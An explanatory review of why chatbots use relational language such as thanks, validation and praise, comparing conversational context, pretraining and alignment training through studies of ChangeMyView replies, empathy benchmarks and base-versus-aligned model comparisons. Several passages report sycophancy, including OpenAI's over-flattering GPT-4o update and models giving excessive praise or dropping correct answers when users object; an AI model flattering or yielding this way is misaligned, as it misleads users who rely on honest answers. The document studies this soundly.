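# Why chatbots use relational, socially attentive language: conversational context or fine-tuning

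## What is relational language in a chatbot's reply, and where could it come from?

Relational language in a chatbot's reply is wording that expresses attention to the user, or to the relationship with the user, rather than doing the task. It includes thanks, validation, empathy, reassurance, praise and statements of understanding. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude often use it when nothing in the request obviously calls for it. One possible explanation is that the conversation prompts the model to use language it learned from human writing. Another is that the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant may have made such language a habit.

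OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the announcement of a new ChatGPT model, shows two replies to a user who mentions feeling stressed and asks for relaxation tips. The older model, GPT-5, begins "Here are a few simple, effective ways to help ease stress" and lists them. The newer one, GPT-5.1 Instant, begins "I've got you, Ron — that's totally normal" and mentions "everything you've got going on lately" before giving its list. These two phrases are relational language, and the reply would give the same advice without them. Both lists include breathing exercises, music, a walk outside and a warm shower, and both replies end by offering to tailor the tips.

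The difference could come from training, since OpenAI describes GPT-5.1 Instant as "warmer by default", or from the text each model was given. The user's message doesn't contain the name Ron, so GPT-5.1 Instant must have got it from other text, perhaps a stored note or a profile setting. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5 was given the same text, so comparing the two replies doesn't show what caused the difference.

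### What counts, and what does not

The definition concerns wording, so a single sentence can be relational and also convey task content. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), a study of messages in a board game of alliances and betrayals, labels task content (game moves, reasoning, shared information) separately from social cues such as rapport, apologies, compliments and reassurance. The researchers still found that the two occurred together in the models' messages.

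*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "relational" behaviours, which are directed at the user, from "self-referential" ones, such as a chatbot's claims about its own feelings or life. The relational behaviours are empathy, validation, relatability and explicit mention of a friendship or romance. One of the paper's sample replies, to someone who gets anxious at parties, contains both kinds. "I understand how you feel" is relational, but the model's later claim that it has found deep breaths helpful is self-referential, because it implies a life the model has not had. Relatability is hard to classify because a common way to relate to someone is to claim a similar experience.

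Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user or flattery, is harder to separate from relational language because flattery is relational too. Still, either can occur without the other. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) had three chatbots argue against opinions that people had posted on ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to change their minds. The replies often used relational language while disagreeing, opening with the phrase in the paper's title and then making the opposing case. A model that abandons a correct answer as soon as the user objects is sycophantic even if it says nothing kind.

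Anthropic draws the same line in its standing instructions for one version of Claude, published in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which allow it to "validate the person's emotions without validating false beliefs". *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) varied the two separately in an experiment, changing whether a chatbot was complimentary and whether it adapted its stance to the user's. The complimentary manner raised participants' average rating of social presence, roughly the sense of dealing with somebody, from 3.56 to 4.10. How authentic the chatbot seemed depended on the combination of manner and stance, so their effects are not independent.

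Sycophancy and relational language overlap, so whether a finding about sycophancy applies to relational language depends on what the researchers counted as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty ChatGPT update, counts "validating doubts" and "fueling anger" as sycophancy, along with flattery. Dönmez and Falenska use "sycophantic" for replies that match the social intent of the original post, even though those replies argue against the post.

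### How an assistant is made

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training changes these weights, while an ordinary conversation changes only the text the model reads.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gives the model the start of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). This produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting how a forum discussion continues requires some model of the people in it, including their goals, personalities and writing styles. The model also has to predict how people thank and console each other.

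A base model continues text and has not been trained to answer people, but it can serve as a crude assistant if the text is laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and the model continues from the assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which the prompt also contained fourteen earlier conversations with a helpful assistant. This relies on in-context learning, in which a model adopts a pattern from examples in its context with no change to its weights. If the sample conversations are full of kind remarks, the model will tend to copy those too, which can mislead anyone who wants to know how a base model talks.

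Developers then fine-tune the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies. OpenAI describes its examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models", so a new model can pick up an older model's mannerisms.

Preference training usually follows. The model writes replies to a prompt, the developer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of reply that scored higher more likely. OpenAI's scores reflect whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate model trained on human comparisons to rate replies. There is usually also a penalty if the model being trained moves too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the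 comparisons, without a separate reward model. SFT and preference training together are called alignment training, and a model that has been through both is called an aligned model.

### What the model reads before it replies

The context is everything the model receives before it writes, and the user's latest message may be a small part of it. In a typical product, the context begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer that the user normally does not see. Anthropic uses one in Claude's website and apps to supply the date and encourage certain behaviours, but these prompts do not apply to the API, which programmers use to access the same models. Stored notes from earlier chats may come next, followed by the earlier turns of the current conversation and the latest message. Throughout the context, chat formatting uses markers or labels to show where one speaker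 stops and the next begins. This formatting is part of the context, but much of its effect comes from alignment training, in which the model learned to write as the assistant wherever the marker for the assistant's turn appeared.

Outsiders seldom see all the instructions a chatbot is given. The programmer Simon Willison compares successive versions of Claude's published prompts. When he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule he could not find in them, it described further blocks of instructions covering memory, past chats and web search. A model's description of its own context is not the best evidence, but Willison (2026) concluded in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that crucial portions of the prompt remain unpublished.

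### The two explanations

Suppose a user writes that their dog has died. In the human writing on which the model trained, a condolence usually follows such news, so a good predictor of text will produce one. This is the simplest form of the context explanation. If it is right, relational language should rise and fall with the conversation, and a base model given the same conversation should produce it too. OpenAI's announcement contains at least a hint of this rise and fall. GPT-5 replied plainly to the stressed user, but told someone who had spilled coffee before a meeting, "I'm really sorry that happened". (The label GPT-5 covers an "Instant" and a "Thinking" model, so the two replies may have come from different models.) Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that human-like behaviours were most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching, and less frequent in those about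 careers or trips.

According to the training explanation, chatbots use relational language because developers and raters want it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a default personality designed to be "supportive", and an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, described the default style as warm and empathetic. If example replies have that style, or if raters score it highly, training will make it more likely in replies to all sorts of requests, including ones with no emotional content. If this explanation is right, relational language should appear even in neutral conversations and be rare in the base model.

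| Model and conversation | If context explains it | If alignment training explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model, neutral request | Little | Much |
| Aligned model, distressed user | Much | Much |
| Base model, neutral request | Little | Little |
| Base model, distressed user | Much | Little |

The two explanations make different predictions in only two of the four rows. When people notice a chatbot being kind to them while they are upset, they are seeing a case where both explanations predict the same thing.

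Even the rows that do distinguish between the two explanations can be ambiguous. A warm answer to a question about spreadsheets may come from the system prompt rather than from training. In its 2025 prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic asked for warmth in casual, emotional or advice-driven conversations; in its September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, it asked for "a warm tone" without that condition. A conversation is therefore neutral only if its system prompt is neutral too. Variation between conversations is also ambiguous, because alignment training can teach a model to comfort distressed users and be brisk with programmers. The most informative evidence is the base model's reply to the same conversation.

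### What the choice between context and training leaves out

Relational language can also come from pretraining, which the choice between context and fine-tuning leaves out. If a base model consoles the owner of the dead dog, the conversation prompted the condolence, but the model learned what a condolence is from human writing. In *The language of opinion change on social media*, Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022) studied how people argue on ChangeMyView. One of their examples is "I'm glad to know we agree on this". Comments that changed the poster's mind were 80% more likely than others to point to some similarity of this kind. A chatbot could have learned to write such a sentence from human writing, without a rater's feedback.

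This third source weakens some arguments that seem to favour fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues found much the same profile in chatbots from four companies and suspect that the companies' fine-tuning methods are alike, but their pretraining text is probably alike too. The particular mix of behaviours does support fine-tuning, because the chatbots do a lot of relationship-building but rarely claim to have a family or a childhood, and human writing is full of families and childhoods. Dönmez and Falenska also point to training on human preferences, but they compared aligned models with people and tested no base model, so their comparison cannot separate the effects of alignment training from those of pretraining.

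Pretraining text is no longer purely human. Marks and colleagues include real AI systems among the characters that a model learns to imitate from it. A recent base model may therefore sound like a chatbot partly because its pretraining text includes chatbot output, and the relational language in its replies could come from an older model's alignment training. In Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, alignment training mostly selects and refines one of the many characters already learned, which would make the sources even harder to tell apart.

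There is a more basic difficulty with asking which source a given phrase came from. Write *c* for the context, *w* for the weights and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the successive words of a reply. The probability of the reply is

P(reply | *c*, *w*) = P(*y*₁ | *c*, *w*) × P(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁, *w*) × P(*y*₃ | *c*, *y*₁, *y*₂, *w*) × …

Both the context *c* and the weights *w* appear in every factor, so a single reply can't be attributed to context alone or to training alone. The reply's own opening words also enter the later factors, so a model that happens to start with "I've got you" is more likely to carry on in that vein. One can still ask how the language changes when the weights change and the context stays fixed, or the reverse.

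Commercial updates rarely allow that comparison. In April 2025 OpenAI released a retrained GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic, softened the effect within days by editing the system prompt, and then went back to the earlier model. According to Interconnects AI, a newsletter about language models, the faulty release had changed both the weights and the system prompt. The change from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 has the same problem. Willison's comparison of the prompts shows that the newer one dropped a rule against thanking users for reaching out, but the model had changed too, so either change could have caused any rise in thanks after the switch.

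Even a clean comparison may not give a single figure for each cause. Suppose a base model uses relational language in 10% of replies to neutral requests and 50% of replies to distressed users, and that after alignment training the figures are 70% and 90%. Training has added 60 percentage points in the neutral conversations and 40 in the distressed ones. User distress adds 40 points in the base model but only 20 in the aligned one. The 20-point difference between those last two increases is the interaction effect, the amount by which the effect of context differs between the two models. When it is large, the share of relational language due to training depends on the kind of conversation.

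## How is relational language measured, and how much more of it do chatbots use than people?

Most researchers comparing chatbots with people have identified relational language by counting words, training classifiers on labelled examples, or using a language model as a judge. Each method makes errors, some of which make chatbots look more relational than they are.

### Word counts and trained classifiers

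The simplest way to measure relational language is to count words and phrases such as "thank you" or "sorry". Anyone can repeat the count, but it doesn't account for how the words are used. A model that drafts a thank-you letter for a user would score highly even if it never thanked the user.

Different measures of wording can also rank the same models differently. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) compared the wording of several models' moral judgements. GPT-4.1 Mini had the highest average scores for warmth, closeness to the user and HumT, a measure of how human-like a text's style is, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest. But Gemini used first-person pronouns more often, in 84% of its replies compared with 12% for GPT-4.1 Mini.

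A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Choi, Aiello and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships*, built a widely used set of such examples. They used ten dimensions by which social scientists describe relationships. Among them, "support" means giving emotional or practical aid, "status" means conferring appreciation, gratitude or admiration, "trust" means being willing to rely on another's actions or judgements, and "similarity" means shared interests or outlooks. Three crowdworkers read each of 7,855 short Reddit sentences and marked the dimensions it expressed. The researchers then trained a separate neural network for each dimension, counting a sentence as a positive example if at least two workers had marked it for that dimension.

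Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a sentence expressing a given dimension gets a higher score than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The networks reached 0.83 for support and 0.77 for trust. A simpler model that used only counts of words in standard psychological categories came close on support, at 0.78, but scored only 0.60 on similarity, where the network reached 0.80. Word counts therefore work reasonably well for some kinds of relational language but poorly for others.

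The classifiers have limits that matter for chatbots. Choi and colleagues warn that their models don't distinguish direction, so a sentence offering support and one acknowledging someone else's support can get the same label. The models also classify each sentence without its context and miss sarcasm.

People often disagree about these labels. For *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) had 543 people label 6,000 social media comments with the same ten dimensions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20 to 0.26 for support, depending on the platform, and 0.02 to 0.06 for trust. Cercas Curry et al. prefer a pairwise measure, on which trust scores much higher (0.59 to 0.77). However, that measure is highest for the labels people hardly ever used, so it may mostly reflect pairs of annotators who both left a label blank.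 If people barely agree on which comments express trust, it is hard to say what a classifier of trust has learned.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that answers a question about a reply, such as whether it validates the user's feelings. Unlike Choi and colleagues' classifiers, a judge can read the whole exchange. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, used GPT-4o as the judge in a test called ELEPHANT. Its yes-or-no labels matched the majority of three human annotators more than 83% of the time on every question, with 150 examples checked per question.

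ELEPHANT counts emotional validation as a form of sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT's validation scorer flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent answer. This is a fault in a test of sycophancy, but it makes the scorer close to what is needed for measuring relational language, because acknowledging someone's feelings is relational whether or not the advice that follows is sound.

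Judges do much worse with finer distinctions. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label the politeness strategies in short pieces of feedback, choosing from a long list. The two models picked exactly the same set only 39.8% of the time. GPT-4.1 matched the hand-corrected labels 36.1% of the time, and Claude matched them 34.3% of the time. An exact match is a strict test, but some of the errors were basic. The judges sometimes labelled "really good" as exaggeration even though the speaker had given the work the top rating.

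### The effect of reply length

Long replies have more chances to contain something relational, and more chances to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of ordinary sentences, and a text counts as relational if any of its sentences is flagged. A text of *n* ordinary sentences is then flagged with probability

1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is about 19% for four sentences and 64% for twenty. A chatbot that writes twenty sentences where a person writes four would look far more relational, even if neither had written a kind word.

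Telling a judge to ignore length does not fully remove its effect on scores. The rubric in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) includes the line "Length is not a score", but it also gives the whole reply the score of its strongest sentence, so a longer reply still has more chances to score well. Comparing texts of similar length, or correcting for length afterwards, is safer.

### Chatbots and people on ChangeMyView

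Dönmez and Falenska used Choi and colleagues' classifiers to compare chatbots with people on ChangeMyView, where posters award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The study covered 13,504 posts on social and political subjects and about 865,000 human comments, all written before 2016 and therefore not by chatbots. Of the comments, 7,254 counted as successful because they earned a delta or were written earlier in the same thread by the person who earned one.

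The researchers gave each post to three models: the chat version of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They added "You have one chance to change my view. Answer:" after the post, and each model wrote one reply of at most 600 tokens.

They scored every text in the same way, for nine of the ten dimensions (romance was left out). The classifier scored each sentence, and the text took the score of its best sentence. A text then counted as expressing the dimension if its score reached the 85th percentile. Finally, the researchers corrected for length by giving each text that passed a weight

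*w* = 1/(1 + *z*) if *z* ≥ 0, and *w* = 2 − 1/(1 − *z*) if *z* < 0

where *z* is the text's length in standard deviations above or below the average. A text of average length counts as 1, a text one standard deviation longer counts as 0.5, and a text one standard deviation shorter counts as 1.5.

Nearly all the model replies passed the threshold for trust, often because they opened with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Among the successful human comments, trust was the second-rarest dimension. The table gives the other results and the accuracy Choi and colleagues measured for each classifier on Reddit sentences.

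| Dimension | Classifier's AUC | Odds in model replies, compared with successful human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.77 | Far higher; in nearly all replies |
| Support | 0.83 | 554% higher |
| Status | 0.86 | 159% higher |
| Power | 0.82 | 118% higher |
| Conflict | 0.86 | 99% higher |
| Identity | 0.75 | 73% higher |
| Fun | 0.94 | 70% higher |
| Similarity | 0.80 | 39% lower |
| Knowledge | 0.82 | 47% lower |

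The 554% figure for support is an increase in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Odds 554% higher are 6.54 times as high, which doesn't mean that support is 6.54 times as common. If 10% of human comments expressed support, about 42% of model replies would, or roughly four times the share.

It is also doubtful how much of this "support" is directed at the user. Dönmez and Falenska illustrate the dimension with "I'd feel sympathy for their situation", which expresses sympathy for a third party. Their example of the "status" dimension praises members of the armed forces. In a political argument, a writer can express support and admiration for others without directing any of it at the reader.

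The excess in support also depends on which people the models are compared with. In an appendix, Dönmez and Falenska compare the models with all the human comments, successful or not, and the excess disappears: Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about 8% less likely than people to express support. The two results are hard to reconcile, because together they would mean that human comments in general had about seven times the odds of support that successful ones had. Yet when Dönmez and Falenska describe how successful and unsuccessful comments differ, they mention only knowledge, similarity and comments with no dimension at all. This inconsistency is a reason not to give the 554% figure much weight.

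The percentile threshold is another problem. If the researchers calculated it over the human comments, about 15% of those comments would receive each label whatever they contained. If the nine labels were also independent, about 23% of the comments (0.85⁹) would have none, which matches the share Dönmez and Falenska report. The threshold may also explain the even spread of dimensions, which they take as a sign that people on the forum favour no particular strategy.

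The result for trust is more robust, because it holds in comparisons with both groups of human comments. The label "trust" is misleading, since understanding someone's perspective is not the same as being willing to rely on their judgement, but the phrase is plainly relational. The result does not measure how much of each reply was relational, because one stock opening sentence is enough for a reply to count. The comparison is also slightly unfair to people, because every model reply was a first reply to a stranger, while some of the successful human comments came from the middle of a conversation, where an opening courtesy would be out of place.

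### Do the models mirror the post?

Dönmez and Falenska also tested reciprocity, meaning whether a reply expresses the same dimension as the post it answers. This bears on the context explanation. They compared each model with the successful human comments:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo reciprocated more than people did on three dimensions: support (by 103%), knowledge (69%) and similarity (50%).
- Llama 2 reciprocated similarity more than people did (by 22%) and power less (by 47%). On average it reciprocated slightly less.
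- Mistral also reciprocated slightly less on average, but did not differ significantly from people on eight of the nine dimensions.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to supportive posts are some evidence that context matters. Trust was so common that the researchers left it out of their chart of the models' reciprocity, so these results do not show it varying with the post. A phrase that appears whatever the user writes looks like a habit from training. But the added line about having one chance to change the poster's view was also the same every time, and it could explain the phrase too, because someone trying to persuade a stranger in a single message has good reason to start by conceding something.

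In a final experiment, crowdworkers compared 100 successful human comments, each paired with a reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three people judged each pair, and in 83 pairs the majority thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's mind. This does not show that relational language was the reason, because the preference was much the same whether or not the human comment also expressed trust. The crowdworkers also tended to choose arguments they already agreed with, and they were guessing at someone else's reaction.

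### Newer models and other human baselines

All three models were out of date when Dönmez and Falenska first published the paper in July 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 were about two years old by then. Later measurements use different instruments, so they aren't directly comparable, but most of them also find that chatbots use more relational language than people.

The largest set of advice questions comes from Cheng and colleagues, who collected 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered and gave them to eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, 76% of the models' replies contained emotional validation, compared with 22% of the human answers. The judge's errors would have to fall very heavily in one direction to create a gap that wide. The rate varied between developers and was lowest for the two Mistral models.

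In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) offer a better check on length. They gave 1,000 Reddit posts from people seeking support to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, and compared the replies with the top-rated human comment of at least 100 words. GPT-4o's replies averaged 179 words and the Redditors' 183, but GPT-4o used about eleven empathic "tactics" per reply, such as validating a person's feeling or paraphrasing their words, while the Redditors used about seven. Validation appeared in 89% to 96% of the models' replies.

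The models also ordered these tactics similarly. Most of their replies opened with paraphrase and validation, moved to advice and information, then returned to reassurance. This template fitted 60% to 83% of replies, depending on the model, but only 6% of the Redditors' comments.

The choice of people makes a large difference here too. In an earlier part of the study, Gueorguieva and colleagues hired freelancers with a background in psychology to write the human replies. The template fitted 40% of those replies, and 91% of them contained paraphrase. The Redditors were relational in another way: 68% of them shared an experience of their own, which the models in the earlier part never did. A study that measures only validation will therefore miss much of the relational language that people use.

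More recent models still seem to use relational language, at least in emotional conversations. When *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) scored models in the role of a supporter, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had higher median scores than GPT-4o for demonstrating understanding (5 against 4) and lower ones for giving advice (1 against 3). In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support for people facing verbal harassment, participants rated model replies 5.25 on average for emotional validation, compared with 4.38 for replies by ordinary people and 4.07 for those by experts.

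Outside emotional conversations, chatbots' use of relational language varies more. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), people marked praise they considered excessive or unwarranted in 17.0% of GPT-5.4's replies and 18.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 49.6% on moral questions, 2.8% on school mathematics and zero on economics questions. Excessive praise is only one kind of relational language, but its rate would not differ this much if it appeared regardless of context.

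Zhao found a case in which models, if anything, did less than people to build rapport. People and models wrote feedback that a character in a story might give on, say, a friend's poem. When the character liked the work, people moved towards compliments and enthusiasm, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 kept hedging. Zhao had told the models to be as concise as possible, and they were writing as a fictional person instead of answering a user. Either condition might have removed the usual pleasantries, which would mean that chatbots' extra relational language depends partly on context.

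### Why the excess does not identify its source

To support their view that alignment training is responsible, Dönmez and Falenska point out that the two chat models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, expressed support, status and fun slightly less often than human commenters did. This was less evident in Mistral, which they describe as instruction-tuned.

This is weak evidence. The three models come from different companies and differ in their pretraining data as well as their fine-tuning, so any of these differences could explain the contrast. Mistral had also been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so it can't serve as a base model for comparison. The difference is also the opposite of what we would expect if more alignment training produced more relational language, because the chat models expressed less support and status than people. The most striking result, the near-universal "trust", appeared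 in all three models, so the differences between them can't explain it.

The newer studies also lack a base model, so the excess they found could come from pretraining. Advice columns, counselling guides and customer-service emails may contain far more validation and reassurance than the average Redditor's writing, and a model that imitated them would exceed the human baseline in most of these studies. The results of Gueorguieva and colleagues hint at this. They ranked the tactics by how often each writer used them, and the models' rankings almost matched those of the freelancers with a psychology background, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models seem to have learned a recognisable human way of offering support, which they use with unusual consistency. The style could come from pretraining and the consistency from alignment training, but the comparison with people can't confirm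 either.

Enough studies find a large excess that it needs an explanation, but finding its source requires testing base models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the base and aligned versions of three families of open models on the same tests, including ELEPHANT. They could score the base models' replies to ELEPHANT's open-ended questions only when those replies were coherent.

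## What changes when the same prompt goes to a model before and after alignment training?

Giving the same prompt to a base model and its aligned version is the obvious way to isolate the effect of alignment training, but the base model often doesn't answer. It may repeat the question, ask more questions or add background. Some researchers therefore take a reply the aligned model wrote and check how likely the base model would be to produce each word. Others add instructions or sample conversations to the prompt until the base model answers.

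### Where the base and aligned models disagree

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and aligned models one token at a time. Their method has four steps:

1. The aligned model answers a user's question, choosing its most probable token at every position.
2. The researchers pick a position in the reply and give the base model the question plus everything the aligned model wrote before that position.
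3. The base model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the researchers find where the aligned model's actual choice ranks on that list.
4. They repeat this for every position in the reply.

A position is "unshifted" if the base model also ranks the token first, "marginal" if it ranks the token second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks the token lower. The base model would have been unlikely to write a shifted token at that point.

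Lin and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 prompts. On average, the base Llama 2 7B ranked 77.7% of its chat version's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. They also compared Llama 2 with Vicuna, which other developers made from it by supervised fine-tuning alone, and Mistral 7B with Mistral Instruct. They reported that 5–7% of tokens shifted across the three pairs. That range doesn't quite match the 7.8% of tokens that fell outside the top three for Llama 2 and its chat version, but the share was small for every pair.

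The shifted tokens include several that open relational phrases, such as "Thank" (as in "Thank you for reaching out!"), "Great" (as in "Great question") and "glad". Factual words were mostly unshifted. In one reply about a dog, the base model agreed with the aligned model on "Chihuahua" and on most of the details of its weight and length. The two models disagreed most near the beginning of a reply. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked in the base model's top five on average, and by the end of a reply the base model could give that choice a probability close to 1.

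This is fairly direct evidence that alignment training makes a chatbot more likely to open with thanks or praise. It doesn't show how much more likely, because Lin and colleagues did not count relational tokens separately. Their list of shifted tokens also includes "However", "cannot" and the numeral that starts a list. Even "sorry" is ambiguous, because a fifth of the prompts were harmful requests or attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and models often apologise when they refuse such requests. All of this evidence also comes from old 7B models, fine-tuned with the methods of 2023.

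### Why a few tokens can set the tone

The 5–7% share of shifted tokens understates how much alignment training changes tone. At each position, the base model receives the aligned model's reply so far, so it only has to predict the next token of a text whose tone is already set. Once the reply has begun with "Thank", the base model can easily predict "you". A whole sentence of thanks may therefore contain only one shifted token.

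Agreement at most positions also doesn't mean that the two models would write similar replies. Suppose the base model ranked the aligned model's token first with probability 0.777 at every position, independently. The chance that it would match ten tokens in a row is then

0.777¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. For the first ten tokens of a reply the chance would be lower still, because that is where the models disagree most. After the first difference, each model continues from its own words, and the replies can drift apart.

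*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) shows how much a few inserted tokens can change a base model's reply. A large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model resumes. In one example, Llama 2 70B was asked how many students did not make a basketball team. On its own, it immediately gave a wrong answer. With nudging, the small chat model began the reply with "Sure, I'd" and the base model continued with "love to help you with that". A later nudge, "So, let's", led the base model to work through the problem and reach the right answer.

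The base model wrote most of the friendly sentence, but only after an aligned model had started it. This nudging changes about 10% of the tokens in a reply. On open-ended instructions, GPT-4o rated the nudged replies about as good as those from the large aligned models.

Fei and colleagues also found that base models tend to be uncertain at the positions where aligned models differ from them. The base model's top choice had a probability below 0.5 at more than 80% of those positions, compared with 11% of all positions. This helps explain how alignment training changes the opening of a reply. A question about basketball players could plausibly lead to a bare number, a worked solution or a cheerful offer of help, and the base model spreads its probability over all of them until alignment training concentrates it on one. A message from a distressed user might leave less room for change, since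 people usually respond with condolences, but Fei and colleagues tested mathematics, general knowledge and general instructions, not that case.

### Can context alone make a base model sound like an assistant?

If a few words can bring out an assistant's manner, a longer prompt should be able to do it without an aligned model's help. Askell and colleagues (2021) tried this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, using the fourteen invented sample conversations mentioned earlier. The assistant in them was always polite, and the whole prompt was about 4,600 words long.

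The researchers then moved the effect of the prompt into the weights, a procedure they called context distillation. The model trains to produce, without the prompt, the same probabilities that the original model produces with it. If *C* is the prompt, *w*₀ the original weights and *w* the new ones, training minimises

KL( P(text | *C*, *w*₀) ‖ P(text | *w*) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they match.

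A model trained to be polite through context distillation is polite even when its context contains nothing polite, so by any test that varies the context and the weights, its politeness is due to training. But that training only taught it to reproduce, without the prompt, what a base model already did when prompted. Evidence that a habit is in the weights therefore doesn't show that human raters, or any kind of reward, created it.

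Lin and colleagues used a much shorter prompt. Their method, URIAL, gives the base model a 671-word prompt containing general instructions and three sample exchanges. The researchers rewrote the sample answers to resemble ChatGPT's style. Each answer begins by engaging with the question, goes into detail, often as a list, and ends with a friendly summary. One answer, to a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money, comforts the user and explains what is wrong with the idea.

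GPT-4 scored the resulting replies from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Engagement is the closest of these to relational language, although a reply can be engaging without being kind.

| Model and prompt | Engagement score | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, question in a simple template | 3.09 | 162 |
| Llama 2 7B, plainly written sample answers | 3.23 | 87 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.65 | 200 |
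| Llama 2 7B Chat, an aligned model | 4.70 | 247 |

Adding plain sample answers to the prompt barely raised the base model's engagement score. URIAL, which combines restyled sample answers with instructions, brought it almost level with the aligned model's. With Mistral 7B, URIAL scored 4.74 for engagement, compared with 4.47 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. Length may explain part of the difference between plain and restyled samples, since URIAL's replies were more than twice as long.

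A base model can evidently produce an assistant's manner without any change to its weights. This fits other evidence that pretrained models already contain an "Assistant Axis", an internal direction associated with assistant-like characters. But Lin and colleagues deliberately put the style into URIAL's context, and they chose some of the wording because their token analysis had identified it as typical of aligned models. URIAL therefore does not show that an ordinary conversation brings out this manner.

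URIAL also did less well when other researchers tested it more widely. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared nine base models using URIAL with aligned models from the same families. They used MT-Bench, in which a judge model scores a reply and then the reply to a follow-up question. The aligned model had the higher average score every time. On first replies alone, URIAL scored higher for two models, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used.

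Base models prompted with URIAL did worse on follow-up questions. On MT-Bench, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 with URIAL on first replies but only 5.04 on second ones, while the aligned GPT-4 scored about 9 on both. URIAL's samples contain only one exchange each, and adding samples with two exchanges raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-reply score from 5.31 to 6.44. More samples helped, but the gains levelled off after ten to thirty. MT-Bench measures the quality of replies, so these results don't show that the prompted models became less polite, but they do suggest that a manner produced by a prompt is less stable over a conversation than one learned in training.

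Zhao, Andriushchenko and their co-workers also tested parts of the prompt separately. URIAL's written rules made little difference to the scores. Mistral 7B scored 6.99 with the complete samples and 6.52 with no samples. It scored 6.94 with the sample answers alone, but only 5.90 with the questions alone. Using answers from a different kind of task lowered the score to 4.13. The model's responses seem to depend strongly on what the sample answers look like.

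The same paper found that base models are not always helpless without examples. Mistral 7B scored 6.52 with none, provided the software always chose the most probable token and discouraged repetition. The base model did much worse at other settings, while the aligned model scored about the same throughout. When a base model's replies look incoherent, this may be partly due to how the experimenter samples from it.

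### Style, dialogue and social judgement

Other comparisons measure how alignment training affects language more broadly. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) found something closer to the opposite of a shift toward personal, conversational language across all sorts of writing.

Researchers gave models the first 500 words of human texts in many genres, from fiction to academic prose, and compared each continuation with what the human had written next. They used the linguist Douglas Biber's 1988 method, which counts 67 features of vocabulary and grammar and groups those that tend to occur together. One resulting scale runs from "involved" writing, which is informal and interactive, with many second-person pronouns and verbs such as "believe", to "informational" writing. Most models moved towards the informational end. Human texts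 also drift that way as they go on, so the researchers judged the models against the human continuations.

The base models stayed closest to the human style overall. Llama 3.1's base version did best, and an older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well. Milička and colleagues consider davinci-002 especially useful because, unlike newer base models, it probably did not learn from chatbot output.

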